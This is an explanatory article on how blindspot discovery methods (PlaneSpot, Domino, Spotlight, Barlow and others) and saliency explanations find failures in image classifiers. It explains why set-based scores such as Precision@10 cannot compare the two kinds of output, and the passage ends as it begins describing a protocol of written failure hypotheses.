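# Comparing blindspot discovery methods and saliency explanations for image classifiers

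## What a blindspot is, and what each kind of method returns

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture. Developers usually judge it by its average performance on a set of test images, but a good average can hide a recognisable kind of image on which the classifier fails. Two families of tools help people look for such failures. Blindspot discovery methods sort through the test images and return groups on which the classifier does badly. Explanation methods, of which saliency maps are the best known, describe what a prediction depended on, usually by marking the pixels that mattered in one image. The tools are hard to compare because their outputs are so different.

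*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a neural network that reads chest X-rays for 14 conditions. Its AUC for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, was 0.87. (The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it; guessing gives 0.5.) A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes by eye and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for cases without one. The network therefore did worse on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis can be fatal. The overall AUC hid this because 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain.

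The drain is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) identified the same feature by running a discovery algorithm. The low-performing groups it returned differed from the average in how many images showed a drain. Drains were also unevenly distributed between male and female patients. When the team balanced the data by drain, the performance gap between the sexes, previously significant (p < 0.001), was no longer significant (p > 0.1).

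### The definition

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, give the definition that this field now mostly works with. Take a classifier $f$, a set of labelled images $D$ and a performance measure $p$, such as recall, the share of a class's images that the model labels correctly. A blindspot is a subset $\Psi$ of $D$ that is coherent, meaning that one concept people understand unites its images, and for which

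$$p(f, \Psi) \ll p(f, D \setminus \Psi),$$

that is, performance on the subset is far below performance on everything else. Other papers use the name "error slice" for the same thing.

Both conditions are necessary. A random handful of misclassified images satisfies the inequality, because the model's accuracy on them is zero, but nobody could say what the images have in common or predict which new image the model will misclassify. "Zebras outdoors" is a coherent group, but it is not a blindspot if the model classifies such zebras as accurately as it classifies other animals.

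Whoever runs the analysis decides how large the performance gap must be. In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) required a drop of 10 percentage points in accuracy for their experiments. Coherence is harder to define, because it depends on what a person can recognise and name. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped X-rays by how much of the image signal sits in fine detail and how much in broad shading. In almost every combination of dataset and disease, one cluster had a markedly lower AUC than the rest, but visible or demographic differences did not readily explain these gaps. Such a cluster is a borderline case. It may well be a useful warning about a scanner or a processing step, but under the definition above it becomes a blindspot only once somebody can say what kind of image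 it holds.

Spurious signals are one of several sources of blindspots. Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published failures and sorted them into groups that are rare in the training data, groups that break a correlation the model has learned, and groups with many wrong labels. A group can also be a blindspot because its images are hard to classify. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a hip X-ray fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. A blindspot can also be an entire category. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a collapse on particular diagnoses, whereas the hidden groups in the earlier X-ray work were visual subtypes within one diagnosis.

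### The discovery problem

If somebody has already labelled every X-ray for drains, finding the gap takes only simple arithmetic. Such labels usually don't exist, because collecting them requires anticipating the failure. Plumb and colleagues therefore define the blindspot discovery problem without them. The method receives only $f$ and $D$, with no extra annotations, no tool for producing edited versions of an image and no person to guide it. It must return an ordered list of image sets, $\hat\Psi_1, \dots, \hat\Psi_K$, with the most important first. Each set is a returned group, a guess at a blindspot. The model's true blindspots are a separate, unknown collection of sets, and their number need not be $K$.

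The choice of images in $D$ affects which groups the methods return. For their user study in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) used a held-out test set, as most work of this kind does, because performance on training images overstates how well a model does on new ones. They also ran the methods on one class at a time. If every image in $D$ is a zebra, then every error is a missed zebra, and the returned groups describe kinds of zebra. Running the methods on every image the model classified as a zebra would instead reveal the false alarms.

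The pneumothorax study includes an early and very simple attempt at blindspot discovery. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the network's internal features for all test images of a class, split them with k-means (which assigns each point to the nearest of $k$ centres) for $k$ from 2 to 5, and compared large clusters that differed strongly in error rate. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The method had roughly recovered what the radiologist saw, without using any drain labels. The same procedure failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays. The model there did much worse on degenerative joint disease (AUC 0.76, against 0.91 overall), but that disease made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other, a difference too small for a person to notice.

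### How PlaneSpot works

PlaneSpot, which Plumb and colleagues introduced, refines this idea. It processes one class, $c$, at a time.

1. **Embed.** A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, before it decides on a label, and similar images tend to get similar lists. PlaneSpot cuts the classifier just before its final step and records the embedding of each of the $n$ images. It also records the model's confidence in the correct class, a number between 0 and 1.
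2. **Flatten.** The embedding has hundreds of dimensions. PlaneSpot reduces it to two with scvis, a technique that biologists use to spot small populations of cells in high-dimensional data, and rescales both coordinates to run from 0 to 1. Every image is now a point on a map.
3. **Add confidence.** The model's confidence, multiplied by a weight $w$, becomes a third coordinate, so that each image is a point $(s_1, s_2, w \cdot h)$. Images that look alike to the network but differ in how well it handles them move apart.
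4. **Cluster.** A Gaussian mixture model describes the cloud of points as a sum of bell-shaped blobs and assigns each image to one. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises every additional blob, sets their number.
5. **Rank.** Each cluster becomes a returned group. Its place in the list depends on its error rate multiplied by the number of errors in it.

The product in the last step balances a cluster's error rate against its number of errors. Suppose one cluster has 20 errors among 40 images, another has 50 among 500, and a third has 4 images, all misclassified. Their scores are 10, 5 and 4. Ranking by error rate alone would put the 4-image cluster first, and ranking by number of errors alone would put the 500-image cluster first despite its low error rate.

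In tuning runs on synthetic images with planted blindspots, Plumb and colleagues found that PlaneSpot covered 57% of the blindspots without the confidence coordinate ($w = 0$) and 95% with it ($w = 0.025$). A person can also inspect the two-dimensional map, and when the team did so for real photographs, they saw two ways the clustering step is likely to go wrong. Some blindspots appear as a few scattered outliers, which a blob-shaped cluster can't fit. Others are split across several parts of the map. For example, pictures of cats wearing ties lay apart from the rest of the known blindspot "ties without people", so a clustering algorithm would probably return them as a separate group.

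### How Domino differs

Domino, from Eyuboglu and colleagues, changes both the embedding and the clustering. For photographs, it uses the embedding from CLIP, a separate network trained on image-caption pairs to place each image close to its caption. The idea is that distances in this space follow the concepts people put into words, which should make the groups more coherent. For X-rays, Domino uses equivalent networks trained on images and their radiology reports.

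The clustering step is an "error-aware" mixture model. An ordinary Gaussian mixture asks only where a point lies. Domino's version assumes that each group $j$ also has its own typical mix of true labels and its own typical mix of predictions. With $z_i$ for the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ for its label and $\hat y_i$ for the model's prediction, it looks for the groups that maximise

$$\sum_{i} \log \sum_{j} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

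The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much labels and predictions affect the grouping. At zero, they have no effect, and the method clusters images by appearance alone. As $\gamma$ grows, the method gives more weight to grouping images that the classifier got wrong in the same way, such as false positives, even if the images in a group look somewhat less alike.

Because CLIP also embeds text, Domino can attach a phrase to each group. It averages the embeddings in the group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks from a large set of phrases the one whose embedding best matches what remains. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a standard network used to detect cars in 50,000 photographs. The network made 155 errors, and scrolling through them reveals little. One group held 15 images that the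 network had mostly missed or recognised with low confidence, and the attached phrases suggested photographs taken from inside a car. Other groups held race cars, police vehicles and vintage trucks. One held images with nothing evident in common, which happens fairly often with these methods.

### Spotlight, Barlow and GEORGE

Three other methods recur in comparisons. They fit the same scheme of an embedding, an optional reduction and a rule for forming groups.

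| Method | Embedding | Dimension reduction | Grouping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own | scvis, to 2 dimensions | Gaussian mixture over position and confidence |
| Domino | CLIP or a similar image-text network | PCA, to 128 dimensions | Gaussian mixture over position, label and prediction |
| Spotlight | The classifier's own | None | Search for a compact region with high average loss |
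| Barlow | A separate, adversarially robust network's | None, but keeps only 20 features | Shallow decision tree that predicts errors |
| GEORGE | The classifier's own | UMAP, to 1 or 2 dimensions, or none | Clustering within each class |

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, do not divide up the whole dataset. Their method moves a single sphere through the embedding space. An image at distance $\lVert x_i - \mu \rVert$ from the centre $\mu$ gets the weight $k_i = \max(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2, 0)$, where $\tau$ controls the size of the sphere, and the algorithm adjusts $\mu$ and $\tau$ until the weighted average loss is as high as possible. (Plumb and colleagues list this as a Gaussian kernel, but the weight falls to exactly zero at a finite distance.) Without a limit the sphere would shrink onto the single worst image, so the total weight must stay above a minimum,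 typically 2% of the images for vision models. To find further groups, the method scales down the losses of images it has already covered and searches again. On a network that predicts gender from faces, successive searches brought up faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow or partly hidden, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The minimum size matters a good deal here. At 0.1% of the data the group was difficult to describe, and at 10% it took in many images that the network handled well.

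Barlow, introduced in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), returns a rule along with the images. It takes its features from a second network, trained to give the same answer when the pixels change slightly, because the features of such networks are easier to visualise. It keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier erred and fits a decision tree of at most three levels to them. For photographs of purses, the classifier's error rate was 30.9%. One branch, where a certain feature was weak, had an error rate of 41.8% and contained 64% of all the errors. Visualisations of the feature pointed to the buckle, so the finding is that the classifier misses purses without buckles more often. Barlow ranks its branches by error rate times share of all errors, which for a fixed set of images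 gives the same order as PlaneSpot's product.

GEORGE, introduced in *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), was instead designed to retrain a classifier to perform better on its worst subclass. It clusters the embeddings within each class to get the approximate subclasses this requires. It chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which measures how much closer a point is to its own cluster than to the next one. Standard clustering tended to overlook small clusters, which are often the rare subclasses that the model handles badly, so GEORGE splits the data more finely and then discards the splits that look spurious. This first stage does not use the classifier's errors directly. It returns a set of subclasses, and the user still has to check how the model performs on each.

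### Why the choice of embedding matters

All five methods assume that the images in a blindspot lie near one another in the chosen embedding. Sohoni and colleagues give a reason to expect this in the classifier's own embedding. The classifier's prediction is a fixed function of the embedding, so if two kinds of image had the same distribution there, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A difference in accuracy therefore implies some separation, and a larger difference implies more.

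Halimi and colleagues argue, on the contrary, that training teaches a network to ignore nuisances such as sensor noise, so its embedding suppresses the irregularities that cause some failures. The two positions are partly compatible. The argument from accuracy implies that the groups differ somewhere in the final embedding, but the difference could be a drift towards the wrong side of the decision boundary that is too slight for a clustering algorithm to detect as a group. PlaneSpot's confidence coordinate helps because it measures that drift directly.

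No embedding did best in every experiment. Eyuboglu and colleagues kept their clustering step fixed and swapped embeddings. On photographs, CLIP beat the classifier's own embedding by nearly 15 percentage points in the share of a group's top ten images that belonged to the planted blindspot. The advantage was much smaller where a spurious signal caused the failure, understandably, because a network that relies on drains has to represent them. Plumb and colleagues found that the classifier's own embedding did better on synthetic images of coloured shapes, where using it instead of CLIP raised the share of planted blindspots that Domino covered from 64% to 80%. Coloured squares probably look little like the web photographs on which CLIP trained, so someone auditing a classifier for an unusual kind of image should not assume that CLIP will do better.

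### Groups that come with words

Methods from 2025 and 2026 increasingly return a verbal label with each group, and some reverse the usual order by choosing the words before forming the groups. In *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025), a multimodal language model first proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole, then tags every image with a value for each attribute. The algorithm works through combinations of tags, drops any that fewer than 10 images share, and removes a combination when the classifier does better on it than on a broader one. It returns a list of the remaining combinations, such as "object partly hidden, dim light", each with its images and the classifier's accuracy on them. If the tags are right, this procedure almost guarantees coherent groups, but it cannot return a blindspot for which it has no tag.

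*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works only on concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict a set of named concepts ("dark skin", "asymmetry") and then derive the label from those predictions alone. It clusters the misclassified images by the concept predictions that most affect the outcome, then names the concepts that define each cluster and marks each as present or absent. Because the label depends only on the concepts, these names refer to something the model used, whereas a phrase from CLIP may not. But the method falls outside the discovery problem as stated above, because it requires a concept bottleneck model and concept labels to train it.

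For chest X-rays, *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to embed the radiology report and the scan's metadata as well as the image. The method then lists words that appear more often in the texts of a failing group than in the texts of correctly classified images of the same class. When the team planted a failure linked to medical devices, the list included "tube" and "line". For a planted failure on frontal views, it included "portable", which is relevant because portable machines take frontal images. Interpreting such words still requires someone who knows what they mean, and the quality of machine-written descriptions varies widely.

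### How a saliency map works

Explanation methods begin with a single prediction. Let $S_c(x)$ be the score that the network gives class $c$ for image $x$, and let $x_i$ be the value of one pixel. The oldest and simplest saliency map for neural networks, the input gradient, is the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel:

$$M_i(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The derivative for pixel $i$ measures how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The network computes the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass, the same operation that training uses. For display, software usually takes the absolute value, keeps the largest across the three colour channels, and draws the result as a heatmap over the picture.

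Raw gradients look grainy, because the derivative can jump between neighbouring pixels and between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues proposed in 2017, averages the jumps away. It makes $n$ copies of the image, adds random noise $\varepsilon_k$ drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and takes the mean of their maps:

$$\hat M_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_i(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

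A few dozen noisy copies are usually enough. More noise makes the map smoother, but with too much, the map reflects the network's behaviour on images quite unlike the original.

There is a deeper difficulty with gradients, which averaging over small noise does not remove. Once a feature has pushed a score to its ceiling, a small change in the feature no longer moves the score, and the gradient is zero. Take a one-pixel "network" whose score equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 beyond that. At $x = 2$ the pixel accounts for the whole score, yet its gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with this by following the score all the way from a neutral baseline image $x'$, often plain black, to the actual image:

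$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the toy case with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full score. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, so each one can be read as a pixel's contribution to that difference, not just as the score's sensitivity to the pixel. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over tens or hundreds of steps. The choice of baseline affects the attributions. With a black baseline, for example, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero, since $x_i - x'_i = 0$, even if the network's decision depended on that dark area.

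Other saliency maps score regions instead of pixels. Grad-CAM, one of the most popular, uses gradients to weight the feature maps in a late layer of the network. Those feature maps are coarse, so Grad-CAM highlights broad areas.

### Concept tests and influence functions

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user names. The user supplies example images of the concept, such as stripes, and some random images, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations in one layer of the network. The direction that separates them represents the concept. For each image of a class such as zebra, TCAV computes whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score. It returns the fraction of images for which it would, which gives one number per concept and class. Unlike a saliency map, this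 number describes a whole class, but the user has to think of the concept first, and a high number is not evidence of error.

Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training data. They estimate how the loss on one test image, $z_{\text{test}}$, would change if a given training image $z$ counted slightly more:

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z),$$

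where $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Sorting by this quantity gives a ranking of training images from most helpful to most harmful. The ranking can expose a mislabelled training image behind a mistake. Large networks have far too many parameters for an exact $H^{-1}$, so in practice the values are approximations.

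### A group of images against a map of one

For the collapsed-lung classifier, a discovery method might return forty X-rays that the network mostly misses. These come from the whole test set and show how many such cases there are and how high the error rate is. They don't explain the errors, so somebody has to look at the images and notice that a tube is missing.

A saliency map for the same classifier covers one X-ray. On an image with a drain, the heatmap might light up along the tube, which suggests a reason for the prediction but not how often that reason applies. To identify the blindspot, a reader has to infer that the network relies on drains in general, and then that it will do worse on images without them. Either inference could be wrong. The map is of even less direct help on the images the network misses, because they contain no drain to highlight. The same is true of the purse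 without a buckle, and of any other blindspot defined by the absence of something.

Chen and colleagues note this difference in scope when they call Grad-CAM "sample-specific", and Singla and colleagues built Barlow partly because going through many single-image explanations takes so long. Yet according to Eyuboglu and colleagues, people still commonly look for blindspots by combining tools like Grad-CAM with manual inspection, which is slow and makes it easy for them to find what they expected. Whether this works worse than a discovery method has to be tested empirically, but the usual scores cannot be used for that comparison. Plumb and colleagues point out that these scores take sets of images as input, so they cannot be computed for a heatmap.

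## Why scores built on sets of misclassified images cannot compare the two

Researchers usually score blindspot discovery methods in one of two ways. An error-rate score depends only on the number of images in the group a method returns and the share of them that the classifier gets wrong. Singla and colleagues evaluated Barlow this way, as d'Eon and colleagues did for Spotlight. An overlap score counts the images that the returned group shares with a blindspot somebody has already found or planted. Sohoni and colleagues used overlap to evaluate GEORGE, and Eyuboglu and colleagues used it to evaluate Domino.

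In an appendix, Plumb and colleagues name three problems with scoring the groups of images a method returns when nobody knows the true blindspots. The images in a group may have no concept in common. The model's accuracy on the group may not be representative of its accuracy on similar images. And the scoring works only for methods that return sets of images, which excludes most explanation methods. Overlap scores partly address the first two problems, but they also need a set of images.

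### Scoring a group by its error rate

Ten images drawn at random from a classifier's mistakes have an error rate of 100%, but they are not a blindspot. The branch that Barlow found for purses without buckles had an error rate of only 41.8%. An error-rate score would therefore rank it below the ten random images, even though the branch is the result a developer could act on.

Taking group size into account doesn't help. PlaneSpot orders its groups by error rate times number of errors, but this product would be a poor way to evaluate them. The car detector in the Domino demonstration made 155 errors. If a method returned all 155 as a single group, it would get the highest possible score, 155, but the developer would still have the same unsorted errors.

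Johnson and colleagues used random misclassified images as the baseline in their user study, to imitate a developer who scrolls through errors in no particular order. An error-rate score would rank that baseline at least as high as any discovery method. The score is even less informative for CB-SLICE, which clusters only misclassified images, so every group it returns has an error rate of 100%. Konforti and colleagues therefore rank its groups by averaging how far the wrong predictions in a group agree and how tightly its images cluster around their centre, and they mark down very small groups. A small random set of errors would usually score badly on this measure. But tightness only approximates coherence, and an algorithm can still return a group nobody can readily describe, as with the X-ray clusters that Halimi and colleagues found.

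A perfectly coherent group can still mislead. Suppose a test set contains 200 images of zebras with people, and the classifier gets 180 of them right. Its accuracy on this kind of image is 90%. Suppose it is also 90% on zebras in general, so that zebras with people are not a blindspot. A discovery method now returns the 20 misclassified images. Every one of them shows a zebra with a person, so a reader has no trouble describing the group, and the classifier failed on all of them:

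$$\text{apparent gap} = 0.90 - \frac{0}{20} = 0.90, \qquad \text{actual gap} = 0.90 - \frac{180}{200} = 0.$$

A reader who saw only the 20 errors would conclude that the model never recognises zebras with people. If the method had instead drawn 20 of the 200 images at random, about two would have been errors, and the sample's accuracy would have been close to the true 90%. Selecting images because the model got them wrong causes this distortion, which shrinks only slowly as correctly classified images are added. With all 20 errors and 20 correct images, the apparent accuracy is 50%, still 40 points too low.

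Discovery methods are prone to this because they are designed to return groups with many errors. PlaneSpot's confidence coordinate, for example, can separate the misclassified zebras from the rest. Johnson and colleagues see misleading groups as a predictable result of this design. In their study, a group's coherence did not predict whether the reader's conclusion was correct.

Looking at the model's successes as well as its errors can reduce the distortion. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for object detectors, which locate and name the objects in a picture. A vision-language model rates from 0 to 1 how well each object fits a written description such as "a dumpster that looks like a truck", including objects the detector handled correctly. The method keeps the description only if errors become more frequent as the fit gets closer. "Very distant cars" failed this test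 because the errors followed no consistent trend. Compared with a fixed threshold on the error rate, the trend test improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by a modest 3.7% on average. The test still needs a collection of rated objects.

An error rate requires a number of images and a number of errors, and a saliency map supplies neither. Treating the explained image as a group of one would give an error rate of 0% or 100%, whatever the map showed, depending only on which image the developer chose to explain. TCAV's single number is no easier to score. Influence functions do return images, but from the training set, so the error rate on those images would mostly measure how well the classifier fits its training data.

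### Scoring a group by its overlap with known blindspots

The simplest overlap score is precision. For a returned group $\hat\Psi$ and a true blindspot $\Psi$, it is

$$\frac{|\hat\Psi \cap \Psi|}{|\hat\Psi|},$$

the share of the returned images that belong to the true blindspot. This deals with the false alarm about zebras. If somebody has verified that the classifier has a blindspot for zebras with people, the 20 images earn full marks. If it has none, they match nothing on the list and earn no credit.

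It also usually exposes a random handful of errors. Their average precision equals the blindspot's share of the classifier's errors. If zebras with people account for 15% of the errors, ten random errors will contain one or two of them. But if researchers plant a single blindspot in an otherwise excellent classifier, nearly every error may belong to it, and random errors will score almost as well as a careful method. According to Plumb and colleagues, earlier evaluations mostly planted one blindspot per model. Experiments with a single planted blindspot should therefore include the random baseline, so that readers can see how much the method improves on it.

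Researchers also have to decide how much overlap is enough. Plumb and colleagues object to counting a group as a success merely because it does better than chance. In some of Sohoni and colleagues' results on photographs, as few as one in seven images in a returned group came from the true blindspot, which would make the blindspot hard for a reader to identify. High precision can mislead too. In one Domino experiment, the planted blindspot was people wearing glasses, and the method returned men wearing glasses. All of these images belonged to the blindspot, but a reader might well conclude that the classifier was biased by gender. For this reason, Plumb and colleagues also measure how much of the blindspot the returned groups cover. They count several groups together because a reader who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can work out that the problem is zebras.

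These scores require a list of true blindspots, which is almost never complete for real photographs because nobody can check the model's accuracy on every describable subset of a large dataset. Suppose a method returns ten groups and three match planted blindspots. The other seven could all be false alarms, or they could all be real blindspots that arose by themselves during training, so the false discovery rate could be anything from 0% to 70%. For this reason, Plumb and colleagues report no false discovery rate for their experiments on photographs, only the share of planted blindspots that each method found.

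Konforti and colleagues trained a network to add two handwritten digits and planted two failures in it. Their method, CB-SLICE, also returned a third kind of group, in which the network read a 3 on the right as a 2 and so gave 5 instead of 6. This looks like a real weakness, but it matches neither planted failure, so a strict overlap score would count it as a mistake by the method. The team assessed such groups only by inspecting them.

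Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark to have a complete list of failures. Three researchers studied the errors of several detectors and a segmentation model and defined 42 kinds of failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these definitions. Finally, the team replaced every prediction outside the 42 groups with the correct answer. Because no other failures remain in the benchmark, researchers can count false alarms, but the edited predictions are no longer those of any real model.

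### Precision@10

Matching sets of images is nevertheless still the standard way to compare discovery methods. The most common score is Precision@10, which Eyuboglu and colleagues proposed for Domino and Konforti and colleagues used for CB-SLICE in 2026. Call the true blindspots $S^*_1, \dots, S^*_t$ and the returned groups $S_1, \dots, S_K$. For each returned group, take the ten images that belong to it most strongly, $x_{j1}, \dots, x_{j10}$, and count how many lie in a given blindspot:

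$$P_{10}(S^*_i, S_j) = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{r=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}\left[x_{jr} \in S^*_i\right].$$

Then match each blindspot to the group that fits it best, and average:

$$\text{Precision@10} = \frac{1}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \max_{j} P_{10}(S^*_i, S_j).$$

In Waterbirds, a dataset that many of these papers use, the classifier's task is to tell land birds from water birds. Most birds appear against the matching background, so the two expected blindspots are land birds on water and water birds on land. Suppose a method returns three groups. Nine of the top ten images in the first show land birds on water, six of the top ten in the second show water birds on land, and the third is a jumble. Precision@10 is $(0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75$.

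Zhang and colleagues explain that this score is appealing because methods describe failures at different levels of detail. One method may split a blindspot that another merges with its neighbour, so any measure of recall depends heavily on the rule for matching groups to blindspots. Looking at only ten images avoids much of this difficulty, but it has side effects.

False alarms do not lower the score, because the formula uses only the best match for each blindspot. The jumbled group in the example did not lower it, and a hundred more like it would not either. When Zhang and colleagues reran HiBug2 on their benchmark, it returned 3,666 groups, too many for anyone to read through to find the good ones. It still reached a Precision@10 of 0.63, although a language model judged that only 36% of the groups matched any failure in the benchmark.

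Precision@10 also leaves out every image after the tenth. In Konforti and colleagues' experiments with an ordinary network on Waterbirds, Domino's Precision@10 was 0.53, but only 5% of the images in its matched groups came from the corresponding blindspots. They report this share alongside Precision@10, but acknowledge that the share may favour methods that return many small groups.

The overlap score can also miss exaggeration like that in the zebra example. It can confirm that a group points to a real blindspot, but it doesn't check how severe the failure looks to the person who sees the group. Konforti and colleagues note that their classifier labelled about 80% of land birds on water correctly. CB-SLICE returns only errors, so a group of ten misclassified land birds on water would earn a perfect 1.0 for that blindspot, even though it would make the classifier's accuracy on such images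 look like 0%.

Precision@10 requires ten ranked test images, which a heatmap does not contain. To compare the two kinds of output, researchers could turn saliency maps into groups of images or score both by the pixels they mark.

### Turning saliency maps into image groups

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) clusters saliency maps with a procedure called Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. SpRAy first computes a heatmap for every image using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the model, dividing it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed, until every pixel has a share. It then shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and links similar ones in a graph. Large jumps in the graph's eigenvalues indicate how many well-separated clusters there are.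 Each cluster of heatmaps corresponds to a group of images, so it has an error rate and can overlap with a blindspot.

The team applied SpRAy to horse photographs and an older type of classifier that is not a neural network. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a photographer's source tag, and the classifier had learned to use it. When the team pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from car to horse. SpRAy separated four strategies for recognising a horse, which relied on the horse and rider, the hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide pictures.

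The tag appears in two clusters because of how the procedure compares heatmaps. As Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, set out, a common choice for the similarity of two heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$ is

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The distance compares the maps position by position. Take three tiny maps: $(1, 0, 0)$ marks the tag on the left, $(0, 1, 0)$ marks it in the middle, and $(0, 0, 0)$ marks nothing. The squared distance between the two maps of the tag is 2, but the distance from either to the blank map is only 1. A tag that moves can therefore look like two different strategies, and changing the shape of a picture probably moves it once the maps have a common size. A score that expected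 one group to contain all the tagged horses would penalise the saliency method for a split that the clustering step caused.

Clustering can also improve the result. SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, revealed that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edges of the images. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes in the dataset without noticing this. A score that counted the discovery in favour of saliency maps would overstate what a developer learns from looking at them.

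The outcome also depends on choices unrelated to the saliency method. Delzer and Bender list the layer the maps come from, the method of building the graph, the clustering algorithm and the amount of shrinking. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which extends SpRAy, calls the number of clusters a critical decision. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* repeats the horse analysis with several embeddings and clusterings of the same heatmaps, and recommends looking at an overview of them because how revealing each one is depends on the problem. Making these choices well or badly could change a saliency method's score considerably.

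Some failures are difficult for the procedure whatever the settings. According to *Ensuring medical AI safety*, clustering ordinary heatmaps works only for biases that occupy a definite place in the image. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy struggled with complex features and very uneven groups, although they had deliberately made the task hard by giving the rarest group only 8 of the 800 training images in most of their datasets. Maps from deeper layers can separate features that overlap in the image, such as background texture and an overall colour tint. But people cannot interpret those maps as heatmaps, so using them means scoring something that a user of saliency maps would never look at.

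These clusters also differ from blindspots in a more basic way, because SpRAy groups images by what the model relied on, whether or not the prediction was right. The classifier presumably has a low error rate on images of horses with a source tag, and its failures are likely to be among horses without a tag and other objects with one. A score based on error rate would therefore rate the cluster of tagged horses poorly, even though that cluster exposed the model's reliance on the tag.

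Clustering heatmaps is still a reasonable way to build a discovery method. Researchers could keep the clustering step fixed and test whether heatmaps make a better embedding than CLIP, much as Eyuboglu and colleagues compared other embeddings. This experiment would evaluate saliency maps as input to an algorithm, but it would not establish whether a person looking at one can tell where the model fails.

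### Scoring everything by pixels

The alternative is to measure whether an output marks the right part of the picture. If researchers have trained a classifier to rely on a tag whose position they know, they can compare the tag's pixels $T$ with the brightest pixels $B$ in the saliency map:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap T|}{|B \cup T|}.$$

The score is intersection over union, the area shared by the tag and the map's brightest pixels divided by their combined area. If the tag covers 100 pixels and the map's 100 brightest pixels include 80 of them, the score is $80/120$, or about 0.67.

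A group of forty X-rays marks no pixels, so it has no $B$. If we counted every pixel of every image as marked, the score would depend only on the sizes of the tag and the image, regardless of how well the method chose its group. For example, a tag of 100 pixels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels would always score about 0.002.

Pixel overlap is an incomplete test even of saliency maps. When a blindspot depends on the absence of something, such as a chest drain, $T$ is empty. Poor lighting affects the whole picture, so $T$ would be the entire image, and the score would depend only on how many pixels the map highlights. Even when the score works as intended, it only measures whether the map highlights what the model relied on. A map could outline the source tag perfectly without the reader realizing that horses without a tag are the ones at risk of being misclassified.

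Converting either output into the other's format therefore adds another algorithm to the test or discards what made the output useful. Plumb and colleagues instead propose having a person use either output to write a sentence about where the model fails. Researchers can check that sentence on new images.

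## Turning each output into a written claim about failure

In the first step of Plumb and colleagues' proposed protocol, a reader writes a hypothesis describing a group of images on which they believe the classifier does worse. The hypothesis might be "zebras outdoors" whether the reader looked at forty photographs, a stack of heatmaps or a TCAV score, so researchers can score all three in the same way. They can also score interactive tools this way, even though the output of those tools depends on what the user clicks.

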